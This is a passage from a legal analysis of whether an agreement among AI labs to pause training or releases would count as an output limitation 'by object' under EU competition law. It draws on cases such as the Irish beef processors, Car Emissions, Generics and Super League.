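Evidence of the parties' intentions has a limited role. Under paragraph 54 of *Cartes Bancaires*, an authority does not have to prove that the parties intended to restrict competition, but it may take such an intention into account. Under paragraph 88, intention alone cannot establish an anticompetitive object. The General Court had used the documents from the main banks only as additional confirmation, and they could not support the object finding once the rest of the analysis had failed. Good intentions are not decisive either, under paragraph 167 of *Super League*.

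If an authority found an email in which a lab's executive welcomed a pause as a chance to catch up with a rival, the email would help show that the pause restricted competition by object. But the authority would still need to show from the agreement and its context that the pause was by its nature harmful to competition. The labs also could not end the case by proving that everyone who signed sincerely feared a catastrophe.

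### When benefits to competition cast doubt on the label

Companies may also argue that their agreement is good for competition. In *Generics (UK) and Others* (2020), the Court of Justice explained when this argument can affect whether an agreement restricts competition by object. The pharmaceutical company GSK sold the antidepressant paroxetine. The active ingredient was in the public domain, but GSK still had a patent on a process for making it. Two makers of generic drugs, Generics (UK) and Alpharma, prepared to enter the market, and GSK sued them for infringement. In the settlements that followed, the generic makers agreed to keep their own versions off the market and to stop challenging the patent. In return, GSK paid them and supplied them with a limited quantity of its own paroxetine to sell.

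Under paragraph 87, a settlement of this kind is a restriction by object if the payments have no explanation other than the parties' commercial interest in not competing on the merits. A payment alone is not enough, because it may cover litigation costs or goods that the generic maker actually supplies. A court therefore adds up everything of value that the generic maker received, subtracts whatever has a legitimate justification, and asks whether the rest was enough to persuade the company to stay out of the market.

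The context counted against the companies. Medicine prices fall sharply when a generic version arrives, so the Court considered the market particularly sensitive to delay. It also remarked in paragraph 88 that public authorities, not private companies, are responsible for ensuring that companies comply with the law. A competition authority could use that remark against labs that want to police each other's safety.

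The settlements brought some benefit, because the price of paroxetine fell slightly. Under paragraphs 103 to 107, such a benefit matters only if the parties demonstrate it and it is relevant, specifically related to the agreement, and significant enough to raise "a reasonable doubt" that the agreement is sufficiently harmful. The benefits in *Generics* were minimal and probably uncertain. GSK capped its supply of paroxetine at a level so low that the generic makers had no interest in competing on price, and there was no technical reason for the cap.

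The Court added that this is not a "rule of reason", under which a court would weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms before deciding whether it restricts competition. If an argument under *Generics* succeeds, the only consequence is that the authority has to prove that the agreement has anticompetitive effects.

The Court may no longer accept this argument. It repeated the point in June 2023 in *Super Bock*, a case about a Portuguese drinks company that imposed minimum resale prices on its distributors. Six months later, in paragraph 166 of *Super League*, it held that an authority deciding whether an agreement restricts competition by object need not examine the agreement's negative or positive effects. *Super League* and the skating case were decided by the Grand Chamber, the large panel of judges that hears the most important cases. Monti asks whether the Grand Chamber was distancing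 itself from *Super Bock*. He would prefer to leave pro-competitive effects to Article 101(3) and let companies contest an object finding by proving that the expected harm is unlikely.

The judgments can be reconciled if an authority does not have to look for benefits on its own initiative but must address those that the parties prove. The Grand Chamber also cited *Generics* several times in *Super League*, which suggests that it did not mean to abandon that judgment.

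Even on this reading, the benefit must be to competition. A pause that prevented a catastrophe would benefit the public enormously, but it would not necessarily lower prices, improve models or bring more developers into the market. The labs might argue that shared safety testing makes it easier for new developers to enter, but that benefit would have to come from the pause itself, and labs can share tests without agreeing to pause.

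## The case that a joint pause is an output limitation by object

Labs that agree to a joint pause agree to supply less than each would have supplied alone. Between rivals, this is an output limitation, which the Court of Justice usually treats as a restriction by object. On this view, an authority can apply existing law to AI. It reads the promise to stop, checks that the labs compete with each other, and finds nothing in the context that gives the promise a different meaning. The labs can then give their reasons for the pause under Article 101(3).

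### How each kind of pause fits point (b)

A release delay limits production, the first item listed in Article 101(1)(b). Suppose three labs each plan to launch a new model in March and agree to wait until September. For six months their customers have only the older models, and no lab has to worry that a rival will launch first.

An agreement between labs to cap the computing power used in any training run limits investment and technical development. A lab that can afford more chips, or has found cheaper electricity, cannot use that advantage to train a larger model. The cap also makes it harder for a lab in third place to overtake the leader by spending more.

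An agreement to withhold capabilities limits the quality of the product. For example, labs might agree to remove models' ability to find software flaws before releasing them. A security company testing its own systems would then get a worse product from every lab. Point (b) does not mention quality, but in 2021 the European Commission treated an agreement about the features of diesel cars as a limit on technical development.

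In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield apply EU competition law to several kinds of cooperation between AI companies. They list limits on output or sales among the restrictions by object, along with payments to competitors to delay a launch. They also study the Assist Clause, a commitment in OpenAI's charter to help a rival that is close to building transformative AI instead of racing it. A lab could honour such a clause by slowing its own development or moving its researchers to safety work. Hua and Belfield consider this lawful only if the lab acts alone. If labs reach an understanding that each will adopt the clause, they could breach Article 101 even if none of them ever slows down.

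Hua and Belfield are less worried about the Windfall Clause, under which a lab promises to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold, such as $1 trillion. Labs that all made this promise might hold back sales to stay below the threshold. But this would only be a possible side effect, and Hua and Belfield think the agreement is unlikely to restrict competition by object. A joint pause is different because the labs promise to reduce output.

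The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also support classifying a joint pause as a restriction by object. The Commission generally treats production agreements that limit output as restrictions by object. It makes an exception for partners who decide how much their joint plant will produce, but this does not cover labs that only promise each other to stop, because they have no joint production. The Commission also treats a research and development agreement as a restriction by object if the partners do no real joint research and use the agreement as cover for a cartel, for example to limit output.

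The Commission is more lenient towards genuine research partnerships. Hua and Belfield explain that under the previous guidelines it regarded slower innovation and fewer or worse products as possible effects of such a partnership, likely only if the partners had market power or appreciably reduced competition in innovation. A separate regulation exempts many research partnerships, but partners lose that exemption if they limit their output or sales, with some exceptions, or forbid each other to do research in unrelated fields. The 2023 version keeps both exclusions. Labs that pause as part of a genuine joint research project may therefore have a better case than labs that only pause, but an explicit limit on output would still count against them.

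US law is similar in this respect. Felstead notes that if a US court classified a pause as an output restriction, it would condemn the pause without considering its justification.

### The Irish beef processors

The labs will say they are responding to a danger. The main obstacle to this defence is the European Court of Justice's 2008 judgment in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd*, the Irish beef case that the Court later distinguished in its ruling on French bank card fees.

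Ireland had more capacity for slaughtering cattle and deboning meat than it needed. In 1998 a study for the government and the industry recommended reducing the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, with the companies that stayed compensating those that left. A task force appointed by the agriculture minister came to similar conclusions in 1999 and recommended a compensation fund. In May 2002 the ten principal processors, which supplied about 93% of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) to carry out these recommendations. Overcapacity was about 32% at peak times, and BIDS planned to remove about 25% of processing capacity, equivalent to 420,000 cattle a year.

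Each departing company, or "goer", signed a standard contract to close its plants, or to sell the equipment only to buyers outside the island of Ireland or to the remaining companies as spare parts and back-up. It also agreed to keep the land out of beef processing for five years and not to compete in Ireland for two.

The remaining companies, or "stayers", paid for this through a levy of €2 per animal up to their usual volume and €11 per animal above it. A company that usually slaughtered 50,000 cattle and expanded to 55,000 would pay €100,000 on its usual volume and €55,000 on the extra 5,000.

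BIDS itself notified the Irish Competition Authority of the plan, and in 2003 the Authority went to court to stop it. The High Court held in 2006 that the agreement did not fall under the prohibition, though it thought the agreement would not have qualified for an exemption. On appeal, the Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the arrangement restricted competition by object. In framing the question, the Supreme Court treated the crisis as proven. Independent consultants had advised that the market was unlikely to remove the overcapacity in the near term, and that over time the overcapacity would cause very significant losses and drive processors out of business.

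BIDS argued that it wanted to make the industry more competitive, and that "limiting production" in point (b) meant reducing a market's total output. It said its plan did not do that, because the processors that stayed could meet all the demand. It added that these processors remained free to set their own prices and add capacity, that up to 90% of demand came from outside Ireland, and that four large retailers had strong bargaining power within Ireland.

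The Court rejected these arguments and held that the arrangement restricted competition by object. In paragraph 21 it said that even if the processors had no wish to restrict competition and only wanted to remedy a crisis in their sector, this was "irrelevant" under what is now Article 101(1). An agreement can have a restrictive object even if it also pursues "other legitimate objectives", and the parties can raise those objectives only when they seek an exemption.

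Without the arrangement, the processors could have improved their profits only by competing harder or by merging. The agreement let them avoid both and share the cost of getting competitors to leave. The Court thought this clearly conflicted with the principle that each company must decide its own policy. It also found that the €11 levy restricted competition by discouraging the processors that stayed from growing, and that the rules on plants restricted it by keeping out newcomers, because building a new plant cost much more than taking over an old one.

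The European Commission (2008) welcomed the judgment as confirmation that agreements between competitors to restrict capacity or production are hardcore restrictions. The case then returned to Ireland, where BIDS sought an exemption. The Irish competition authority (CCPC) reports in *Agreements to reduce capacity in the Irish Beef processing industry are prohibited* that BIDS withdrew that claim in 2011, before the High Court ruled, and agreed to pay a substantial part of the authority's costs.

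#### What carries over to AI

In some ways, a joint pause is a clearer case of an output limitation by object than BIDS. The processors could at least argue that customers would get as much beef as before. Labs cannot argue the same about new models, because a pause only works if nobody else supplies them.

Making the pause temporary, even as short as six months, would not help the labs either. BIDS's restrictions on the departing companies lasted two or five years, and the Court held in paragraph 39 that such time limits did not cast doubt on the anticompetitive object and could matter at most for an exemption. The processors had also acted openly, after a study and a ministerial task force had recommended such a scheme, but the Court still found a restriction by object.

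#### Profits and safety

The labs' best reply is that the crisis in BIDS threatened the processors' profits, and they dealt with it by paying competitors to leave. Their remedy was therefore almost the same thing as the harm to competition. A lab that pauses because its model could help someone make a virus gives up revenue to protect people who may never become its customers. A pause also leaves every lab in the market, whereas the beef plan would have permanently closed plants and made it harder for anyone to replace them.

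This distinction is somewhat persuasive, because the Court's reasoning relied heavily on profitability and market structure. BIDS did not involve a danger to the public, so the Court did not have to decide how to treat one. But in paragraph 21 the Court referred to legitimate objectives in general, not only commercial ones, and left them to be considered under the exemption.

A joint pause would also benefit the labs commercially, even if every lab is sincere. Each lab spends heavily on training partly because its rivals do, so a joint pause would ease some of the pressure on all of them. More importantly, a cautious lab could slow down alone, but it wants an agreement to avoid the risk of losing customers to labs that carry on. An authority would therefore say that the labs have replaced the risks of competition with cooperation.

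An earlier case about French beef suggests that labs facing a real emergency might get smaller fines for a pause that is still treated as a restriction by object. French federations had made agreements that, according to an advocate general's opinion for the European Court of Justice, had the object of suspending beef imports and fixing minimum prices for certain cattle. The Cattle Site's *Commission Welcomes Judgment in French Beef Case* reports that the Commission reduced the fines by 60%, notably because of the "mad cow" disease crisis. The lower EU court increased the reduction to 70% but largely upheld the Commission's decision. The federations had restricted prices and imports, so the case is weak evidence about agreements that protect public health.

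### The carmakers and AdBlue

A pause in training restricts research more directly than it restricts current sales, so the closest precedent is the Commission's *Car Emissions* decision of July 2021. It concerned selective catalytic reduction, a system that injects a fluid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to help break down nitrogen oxides. In some driving conditions, using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust more thoroughly, but the owner then has to refill the AdBlue tank more often or the manufacturer has to fit a larger one.

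Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about these systems. On 25 June 2009 they agreed to use small AdBlue tanks in Europe that would last 10,000 km between refills. According to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the official summary of the decision, most manufacturers would need a tank of 8 to 10 litres for this range, at an assumed consumption of 0.8 to 1.0 litres per 1,000 km. The companies knew that using more AdBlue could clean the exhaust beyond the legal standard, but signalled to each other that they would not aim for this. They also exchanged information about the tank sizes, ranges and assumed consumption of their different models.

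They did not carry out the plan. Their tanks stayed much larger than the sizes they had discussed, and in October 2014 they confirmed at a meeting that they could not agree on a uniform tank. The Commission still found an infringement that had lasted more than five years. *Uncharted legal territory* (Hornkohl and Jorna, 2021) explains that an agreement can restrict competition by object without being implemented. A joint pause could therefore be unlawful even if the labs broke it within a week.

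#### Why limiting technology was enough

The Commission stated that the case concerned only technical coordination, not prices, costs or quantities. In a letter sent to the carmakers on the day of the decision, *Case AT.40178* (2021), the Commission's competition department explained why the conduct was harmful "by its very nature". The companies could have competed on tank size, the distance between refills and how far they cleaned the exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Coordinating on these features could limit both technical development and customers' choice.

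Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the companies had the technology to reduce emissions further but avoided competing on its full potential, according to EU Reporter. Hornkohl and Jorna summarize the lesson as a rule that engineers may "cooperate but not limit the full potential of any type of technology". Applied literally, this rule would prohibit almost any joint pause, because the labs would be agreeing to leave some of AI's potential unused.

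The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler, which had reported the contacts in December 2015, received full immunity and avoided a fine of about €727 million. To calculate the fines, the Commission took 16% of each company's 2013 sales of new diesel cars with the system and multiplied this by the 5.27 years of the infringement. It then added another 16% of those sales as an "entry fee", the surcharge its fining guidelines apply to price fixing, market sharing and output limitation.

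All three companies received a 20% reduction because the Commission had never punished a cartel solely on the basis of point (b). This saved BMW about €93 million. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW Group complained that the case was "uncharted territory" and that the Commission had still applied the standards for classic cartels. Hornkohl and Jorna defend the limited discount because the Treaty explicitly mentions limits on technical development. The Commission described the reduction as exceptional, and the 2021 decision now provides a precedent, so AI labs should not count on getting one.

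The decision is weaker as a precedent because the companies settled, accepting the Commission's findings instead of testing them in court. The Commission also dropped a second part of the case, about particulate filters for petrol cars, because it lacked evidence. If labs invoked the *Budapest Bank* requirement of robust experience, one settled decision about technical development would be weak evidence of that experience. An authority would do better to treat the pause as an output limitation, with which it has much more experience.

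#### Floors and ceilings

The letter also lists cooperation that the competition department saw no reason to investigate further. The carmakers jointly developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue, but each programmed it separately for its own cars. They focused their joint work on liquid systems while remaining free to develop other technologies. They set minimum quality requirements for parts, which each company could exceed, and standardised the filler neck so that drivers could use any bottle or pump.

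These examples suggest a distinction between floors and ceilings. Labs could probably agree on a minimum set of tests for dangerous capabilities, provided that each could test more strictly and decide for itself what to do with the results. A joint pause is a ceiling because it forbids a lab to go further even if the lab thinks it can do so safely. An agreement to take no more safety precautions than the EU's AI Act requires would also be a ceiling, and would closely resemble the carmakers' agreement.

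### The recycling cartel

In April 2025 the Commission again fined carmakers for agreeing not to compete on something that benefits the public. Agence Europe's *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA €458 million* reported that all the companies admitted their part and settled. Mercedes-Benz avoided a €35 million fine by revealing the cartel. Reuters' *VW, Stellantis and other carmakers hit with US$495mil EU cartel fine* (2025) reports that the cartel ran from May 2002 to September 2017 and that the industry association ACEA organised its meetings and contacts. On the same day the UK authority imposed fines of more than £77 million over similar conduct, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*.

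The case concerned the recycling of end-of-life cars. According to Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025), the carmakers agreed not to pay dismantlers for recycling services and not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled or how much recycled material their new cars contained. Buyers who cared about recycling could not easily compare cars, so the manufacturers were under less pressure to do more than the law required.

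The refusal to pay dismantlers resembles price fixing by buyers, so this case is weaker support than *Car Emissions* for treating a limit on technology alone as a restriction by object. The advertising part is closer to AI, because labs that agreed not to publish their models' safety test results would also be hiding a difference between their products. A joint pause does not require such an agreement, and labs could publish more about safety while they paused.

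### Holding back a feared harm

In both car cases, more competition would have benefited the public, because the carmakers could have offered cleaner exhausts or more recyclable cars but agreed not to compete on either. Labs that pause, by contrast, would be withholding AI systems they fear, and they believe competition makes the danger worse. If they are right, their agreement benefits the public.

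This is a large moral difference, but its legal weight is less certain. In *Car Emissions* the Commission did not have to show that the agreement made the air dirtier. Hornkohl and Jorna point out that it did not even determine whether the companies had met the emission standards. It relied on the loss of competition over features that mattered to customers. The Commission also mentioned that the smaller tanks made cars lighter, which reduced fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions, but it still classified the agreement as a restriction by object.

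The distinction is strongest for a narrow release limit. If labs agree only to block instructions for making a virus, it is hard to name a legitimate form of competition that suffers, since few lawful customers would choose a model because it provides them. The distinction is much weaker for a general pause in training. The next model might be dangerous, but it might also write better software or help develop medicines, and a pause would delay those benefits for customers.

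Hua and Belfield note that competition law usually treats a race as something that gives consumers better and more innovative products, including safer ones. Labs that seek an exemption would therefore also need evidence that racing makes AI less safe. A supporter of the object label would add that if competition is too dangerous in this industry, legislators should restrict it, and the labs are free to ask them to. In its letter to the carmakers, the Commission's competition department did not object to a common position on future emissions laws, as long as the companies did not use it to coordinate their conduct on the market. On the same terms, AI labs could jointly campaign for a law that required all of them to pause.

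## The case that a genuine safety agreement has no anticompetitive object

A joint pause reduces output, and the labs would gain little by denying it. They would do better to argue that the reduction is only a means, and that the agreement's object is to keep dangerous models away from the public. If a court agreed, it would not classify the pause as a restriction by object, and the labs could rely on the Wouters exception. The case law behind this defence concerns football, music licensing, electricity and bank cards. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has never ruled on a joint AI pause, and no court has endorsed extending those cases to AI.

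### The purpose of the restraint

Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, a law professor at the London School of Economics, made the main argument in *Legitimate aims and restrictions by object (I)*, a February 2024 post on the blog Chillin'Competition. He takes "object" in its plain sense, as the objective purpose of a restraint. The Wouters exception covers restraints that are genuinely necessary for a legitimate objective. He argues that such a restraint has no purpose apart from that objective, so it is anticompetitive by nature only if the objective is.

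On this reading, the Court removed no protection when it ruled in December 2023 that the Wouters exception does not cover restrictions by object, because an agreement that deserved the exception never had an anticompetitive object. Weatherill (2024) disagrees in *Changing the law without admitting it*, arguing that the Court used to apply the Wouters test first, and that an agreement which passed it escaped Article 101(1) without any inquiry into its object or effect. As late as 2017, the Court wrote that a decision with a restrictive "object or effect" does not necessarily fall under the prohibition. If Weatherill is right, the Court has narrowed the exception, and a necessary pause could be among the agreements it no longer covers.

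Ibáñez Colomo also argues that "price-fixing" and "market sharing" are not restrictions by object in the abstract. These labels describe an agreement's form, and a court must still determine the agreement's purpose from its context. He writes that even coordinated output restrictions can fall outside Article 101(1), though his example is a copyright society. He does not discuss AI, so a lab's lawyer would have to argue that "output limitation" is also only a label, and that preventing a catastrophe is a legitimate objective, just as protecting composers is.

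#### Music royalties and an electricity discount

The copyright example is the CJEU's *Ministère public v Jean-Louis Tournier* (1989). SACEM, the French society that collects royalties for composers and music publishers, charged discotheques a single tariff for the works of many composers, who might otherwise have competed on price. It also refused to license only the foreign part of its repertoire. According to the passage Ibáñez Colomo quotes, copyright societies pursue a legitimate aim when they protect their members' rights against users of recorded music, and their contracts restrict competition only if they go further than that aim requires. SACEM could therefore insist on licensing its whole repertoire, unless partial access would have protected its members just as well without raising the cost of managing contracts and monitoring use.

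Labs can cite Tournier as a precedent in which a legitimate aim took copyright societies' joint pricing outside Article 101(1) altogether. But that aim did not cover everything the societies did, and the Court held in the same judgment that Article 101 prohibits national societies from jointly refusing to deal directly with users in other countries. A copyright society also provides a service that composers could hardly provide alone, since none of them can check what every discotheque plays. A joint pause provides no such service. Labs already develop and sell models separately, and the agreement would only stop them from doing so.

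Ibáñez Colomo's more recent example, *EDP* (2023), concerned a joint promotion by the Portuguese electricity company EDP and the Sonae group's supermarket chain, Modelo Continente. The supermarket side promised not to sell electricity in mainland Portugal for two years. He points out that the Court accepted that even a market-sharing promise can escape the prohibition if it is ancillary to the main transaction. To rely on this reasoning, the labs would need a main transaction, such as a joint research project, which a pause agreed on its own lacks.

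The companies in *EDP* also lost. HSF Kramer's *Non-compete clauses in cooperation agreements* (2023) reports that the Portuguese court had asked whether such a promise could restrict competition by object even if consumers benefited from the partnership and the promise was limited in time. The Court said it could, if it was sufficiently harmful to competition, according to LexBlog's *EDP* (2023). Iberian Lawyer's *TRL upholds €34.4m sanctions to EDP & SONAE* reports that the Lisbon Court of Appeal then upheld fines totalling €34.4 million. *EDP* is therefore good authority that an agreement's form does not settle its classification, but a poor example of an agreement that avoided being classified as a restriction by object.

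#### The Bulgarian lawyers' fees

The hardest case for Ibáñez Colomo's argument is the CJEU's *Em akaunt BG* (2024), decided a month before his post. It began with an insurance claim for a stolen vehicle. The Sofia District Court found the claimant's legal fee of 1,070 leva (about €547) excessive and allowed 943 leva. The claimant objected that this was below the minimum tariff set by the Supreme Council of the Legal Profession, whose members are lawyers elected by other lawyers.

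The Sofia court thought that minimum fees served a legitimate aim, the quality of legal services, and were proportionate because they gave lawyers enough income to live decently, do good work and keep developing professionally. If necessity for a legitimate aim determines an agreement's object, the CJEU should have examined whether the fees were necessary. Instead, it identified the tariff as horizontal price fixing and relied on experience showing that such conduct raises prices and reduces production. It held that the tariff was a restriction by object whatever the level of the fees, and that legitimate objectives could not justify it "in any event".

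A commenter signing as Lucano raised this case under Ibáñez Colomo's post. Ibáñez Colomo replied that the judgment repeats a long and uncontroversial line of case law, and that companies must substantiate a legitimate aim, not just claim one. He cited other cases, including *Budapest Bank*, in which competitors had set a common price without automatically restricting competition by object. His reply is only partly convincing, because the CJEU treated the quality argument as irrelevant once it had found price fixing, rather than rejecting it for lack of evidence.

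Monti recalls an older case with a similar result, *Binon* (1985). An agency that distributed nearly 70% of Belgian newspapers defended fixed retail prices as a way to pay for the return of unsold copies and keep a wide selection of titles in the shops. The Court held that such agreements restrict competition "of themselves", and that the agency's reasons could count only towards an exemption. A wide choice of newspapers is at least as respectable an aim as that of the copyright society in *Tournier*, so the parties' aims alone do not easily explain why the two cases were decided differently.

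The labs can still distinguish the Bulgarian tariff by who profits from it. Weatherill observes that the Bulgarian lawyers, and Lithuanian notaries in a similar case that month, gained directly from the prices they set. FIFA does not gain as directly when it regulates what players' agents may charge, and he thinks it plausible that such rules are not restrictions by object. The Court has since left the question open. In July 2026, the CJEU's *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV* (2026) left the German courts to decide whether the German football federation's rules on agents restrict competition by object. Those rules include a ban on commissions for transfers of minors.

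A joint pause falls between the two. Labs that pause give up sales, unlike lawyers who raise their minimum fee. But the labs also save some of what they would have spent racing each other, and they restrain themselves rather than a separate group such as agents.

#### The charge of circularity

Lucano also suggested that the argument is circular, asking whether a proportionate measure would not fall outside Article 101(1) anyway. The Wouters exception applies only after a judge has ruled out a restriction by object. But under Ibáñez Colomo's argument, the judge would have to decide whether a pause is necessary as part of identifying its object. A pause found necessary would already be lawful, so the Wouters exception would add little.

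Ibáñez Colomo's *Legitimate aims and restrictions by object (II)* (Chillin'Competition, 2024) gives part of an answer by examining selective distribution, where a manufacturer sells only through approved dealers. Since 1977, such a system has escaped Article 101(1) if the product requires it, the criteria for dealers are objective and applied equally, and they go no further than necessary. A maker of luxury handbags can usually meet these conditions, while a maker of running shoes may not. Ibáñez Colomo argues that failing them does not automatically make the shoe maker's system a restriction by object, although some lawyers conclude that it does, because the shoe maker is still trying to protect its brand image. The system loses a safe harbour, and a court must then examine its object and effects in the usual way.

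In his account, therefore, necessity can prove that a restraint has no anticompetitive object, but a restraint does not have such an object merely because it is unnecessary. If labs paused for nine months when three would have been enough, they would lose the safe harbour, but the extra six months would not in themselves make the pause a restriction by object.

This helps labs that set a pause slightly too long, but it does not fully answer the charge. A necessary pause would still escape before the judge reached the *Wouters* exception, which an unnecessary pause could not use. The Court has also since kept the question of object separate from the question of necessity. In *ROGON*, it required that the federation's rules not restrict competition by object and, as a further condition, that they be appropriate, necessary and proportionate.

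Another reader pointed out that in *Wouters* the Court found that the Dutch Bar's ban had an adverse effect on competition but still upheld it. Ibáñez Colomo replied that an agreement can affect prices or other features of competition without restricting it in the legal sense. The wording of *ROGON* fits the reader's view better, because the Court describes means that have an "inherent effect" of restricting competition but do not go beyond what is necessary. If a legitimate aim only excuses a restriction, it cannot show that no restriction existed.

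A more modest version of the purpose argument avoids the circularity. At the first stage, the judge would ask only whether the agreement's terms make sense as a way to reach a legitimate aim rather than to suppress competition. The judge would consider whether a milder measure would work equally well only at the Wouters stage. *Cartes Bancaires* supports this version. The Court accepted there that the French banks' fees could be a contribution towards the cost of signing up shops, without asking whether lower fees would have been enough.

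Even the modest version of this argument must be consistent with two judgments. In the Irish beef case, the Court held that a legitimate aim does not rule out an anticompetitive object. After the Court's 2026 judgment on Portuguese football clubs, the analysis of object is fundamentally "competition-based", according to Competition Bulletin (2026). The labs would therefore have to show that their agreement makes AI safer by some means other than ending the rivalry between them. A general pause would probably fail this test, because it is meant to work by stopping that rivalry. A shared refusal to release models that help people make viruses has a better chance, because it works by keeping that capability out of the product and lets the labs go on competing over everything else.

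### Too little experience to presume harm

The labs can also argue that nobody knows enough about joint AI pauses to presume them harmful. This argument relies on the requirement of robust experience in *Budapest Bank* and does not depend on anyone's motives.

The Hungarian banks' uniform card fee in that case looked like price fixing, but the Court held that a national judge could not ignore conflicting evidence on whether the fees would have been even higher without the agreement. Monti compares the requirement of experience with US antitrust law, where courts condemn a type of restraint automatically only if they know it well enough to predict that it would fail a full examination.

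Experience with cartels shows that rivals who cut production tend to raise prices, but not how much AI customers could buy over several years with and without a pause. A serious accident could lead governments to ban a whole class of models, which might leave customers with less choice than a six-month pause would. This possibility would give the labs a counterfactual like the Hungarian banks', in which the market might have been worse without the agreement. The labs' version is far more speculative because it depends on an accident that has not happened and a ban that no government has announced, whereas economists could estimate the fees in the Hungarian case.

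#### Lundbeck

The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from novelty in *Lundbeck* (2021). Lundbeck, a Danish pharmaceutical company, sold the antidepressant citalopram. Its patent on the active ingredient had expired, but it still held patents on ways of making it. In 2002 it paid several generic drug makers to stay off the market for a time. Neither the European Commission nor the EU courts had condemned such an agreement before. Lundbeck complained that the Commission had classified the agreements as restrictions by object to avoid the factual analysis needed to prove effects. The Court upheld the classification, holding that an agreement can restrict competition by object even if no agreement of the same type has been condemned before, as long as it is sufficiently harmful to competition.

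*Budapest Bank* and *Lundbeck* are compatible if the required experience is of the underlying form of coordination rather than the particular type of contract. The agreements in *Lundbeck* were a new version of an old practice, paying a potential competitor to stay out of the market. The definition the Court repeated in *ROGON* supports this reading. An agreement restricts competition by object if its characteristics, viewed in their economic and legal context, allow a court to link it to a form of coordination that is harmful by its very nature.

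The Court took that definition from *Banco BPN* (2024), the case in which Advocate General Rantos had opposed a requirement of experience. Portuguese banks had exchanged confidential information about their future lending terms, and the Court held that an exchange of information could be a restriction by object even without a wider cartel.

An authority could therefore rely on its experience of output limitations in general. The dispute is then about how closely the new agreement has to resemble the old ones. Both the Irish beef plan and a joint pause are agreements between competitors to supply less, but only the pause involves a product that has failed a safety test, and there is hardly any case law on agreements of that kind.

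The labs' best reply is that the Court rejected a loose comparison in *Cartes Bancaires*, when it refused to equate the French card fees with the Irish beef plan. Labs could argue that a pause tied to a specific danger also differs from the beef plan, because the beef processors were removing excess capacity and the labs would not be. This reply is weaker for a general cap on computing power, which restrains investment whether or not a particular model is dangerous.

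The novelty of a joint pause is more likely to get the labs a fuller examination than to keep the pause out of the by-object category. The law firm Ashurst reads the 2026 judgment on the Portuguese clubs as meaning that the more obviously harmful a restriction is, the less an authority needs to analyse its context. On that reading, an authority would need more analysis for a pause whose harm is open to doubt. In Chillin'Competition's *NEW PAPER* (2024), Ibáñez Colomo similarly argues that an authority can easily establish an anticompetitive object in obvious cases but has to work harder in those that call for more care. In the paper announced there, *Restrictions by object under Article 101(1) TFEU* (2024), he maintains that the category nevertheless has clear and finite boundaries. If the authority still found sufficient harm after the fuller examination, novelty would at most reduce the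 labs' fine, as it did for the carmakers in *Car Emissions*.

### Published tests and thresholds

FIFA and UEFA lost the *Super League* case because they could block new competitions without any objective criteria. Before anyone pauses, labs could avoid that fault by publishing the tests a model has to pass, the names of the evaluators, the score at which work stops and the conditions for resuming it. The same rules would apply to every lab, and nobody could use them to hold back a particular rival.

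Weatherill's reading of *Super League* gives this argument some support. He sees the missing criteria as the core reason for the finding against FIFA and UEFA. He thinks that with a fair procedure they could still refuse to approve a closed league, because the object of the refusal would be to defend a model based on sporting merit. On this reading, good criteria can help show that a restriction is about something other than competition. Neither Weatherill nor the Court has applied this reasoning to AI.

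#### A regulator's rules and a pact among equals

The objection is that the criteria in *Super League* address a power to exclude rivals, which is not the problem with a pact among labs. Esposito, de Almeida and Paulesu, in *EU Contract Case Law July December 2023*, treat paragraph 147 as central to the judgment, which concerns the power to deny "any competing undertaking access to the market". Criteria limit how a gatekeeper can use that power. A joint pause among equals may have no gatekeeper, and it harms competition because each lab has promised to stop.

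The Bulgarian tariff is a useful test of this objection. The lawyers' council had published it, it applied to every lawyer, and it based fees for civil proceedings on objective factors such as the number of claims and their value. It was probably clearer in these respects than a safety test for AI would be, but the Court still found a restriction by object.

The agreement's form is less of a problem. In *ROGON*, the Court stated that the Wouters exception can apply to agreements between undertakings as well as to decisions by their associations. In *Em akaunt*, it said that the exception applies "in particular" to the rules of professional and sporting bodies. Neither statement excludes a pact among labs. But as the German court in *ROGON* pointed out, the exception had so far succeeded only for professional bodies with regulatory powers and for sports organisations governing their own sport.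 Labs that sign a contract with each other have neither role.

The Court widened the exception in *ROGON* by holding that a federation's rules can qualify even if they affect companies outside the federation, such as agents. A joint pause would also affect outsiders, because labs that train less would buy less computing power from cloud companies that never signed the agreement. That effect alone would not rule out the exception.

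The Court's reasons are harder to apply to AI labs. It noted that clubs, federations, players and agents have to cooperate to some extent, because football would otherwise lose its appeal for spectators. AI labs do not need each other's cooperation to make a good model. They could answer that an accident at one lab would damage all of them, which gives them a shared interest in safety. The Court has not said whether this different kind of dependence counts.

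It also matters who writes the criteria. A body that uses regulatory powers expressly conferred by a Member State, in the public interest and under the state's effective control, is not acting as an association of undertakings, so its rules fall outside competition law. The Bulgarian lawyers' council did not qualify because no public authority reviewed its work, even though a statute made its tariff binding on the courts. A government that simply made the labs' own thresholds compulsory could run into the same difficulty. Bulgaria has since amended its law, and EU Law Radar's *Case C-588/26, Tetilovi* reports that another Bulgarian court has asked whether the amendments circumvent the 2024 judgment. The case, which is still pending, concerns fees for lawyers whom the bar appoints to represent absent defendants.

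#### What criteria can still change

Published tests may help the labs independently of *Super League*, because they change what the labs have promised. A fixed pause bars every lab from releasing a new model before the agreed date, however safe the model is, whereas an agreement based on tests lets a lab release a model as soon as it passes. Labs then have a reason to compete to build powerful models that pass, and the agreement begins to resemble a minimum safety standard.

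An agreement preserves a lab's full incentive to invest in safety only if the lab's release depends on its own results. In Alaga and Schuett's evaluation-triggered pause, one failed test also stops other developers of similar models. A lab that has invested heavily in safety would gain less from that investment, because a careless rival's failure could stop both of them. The labs could reduce this problem by letting the other developers resume as soon as they show that their models lack the dangerous capability.

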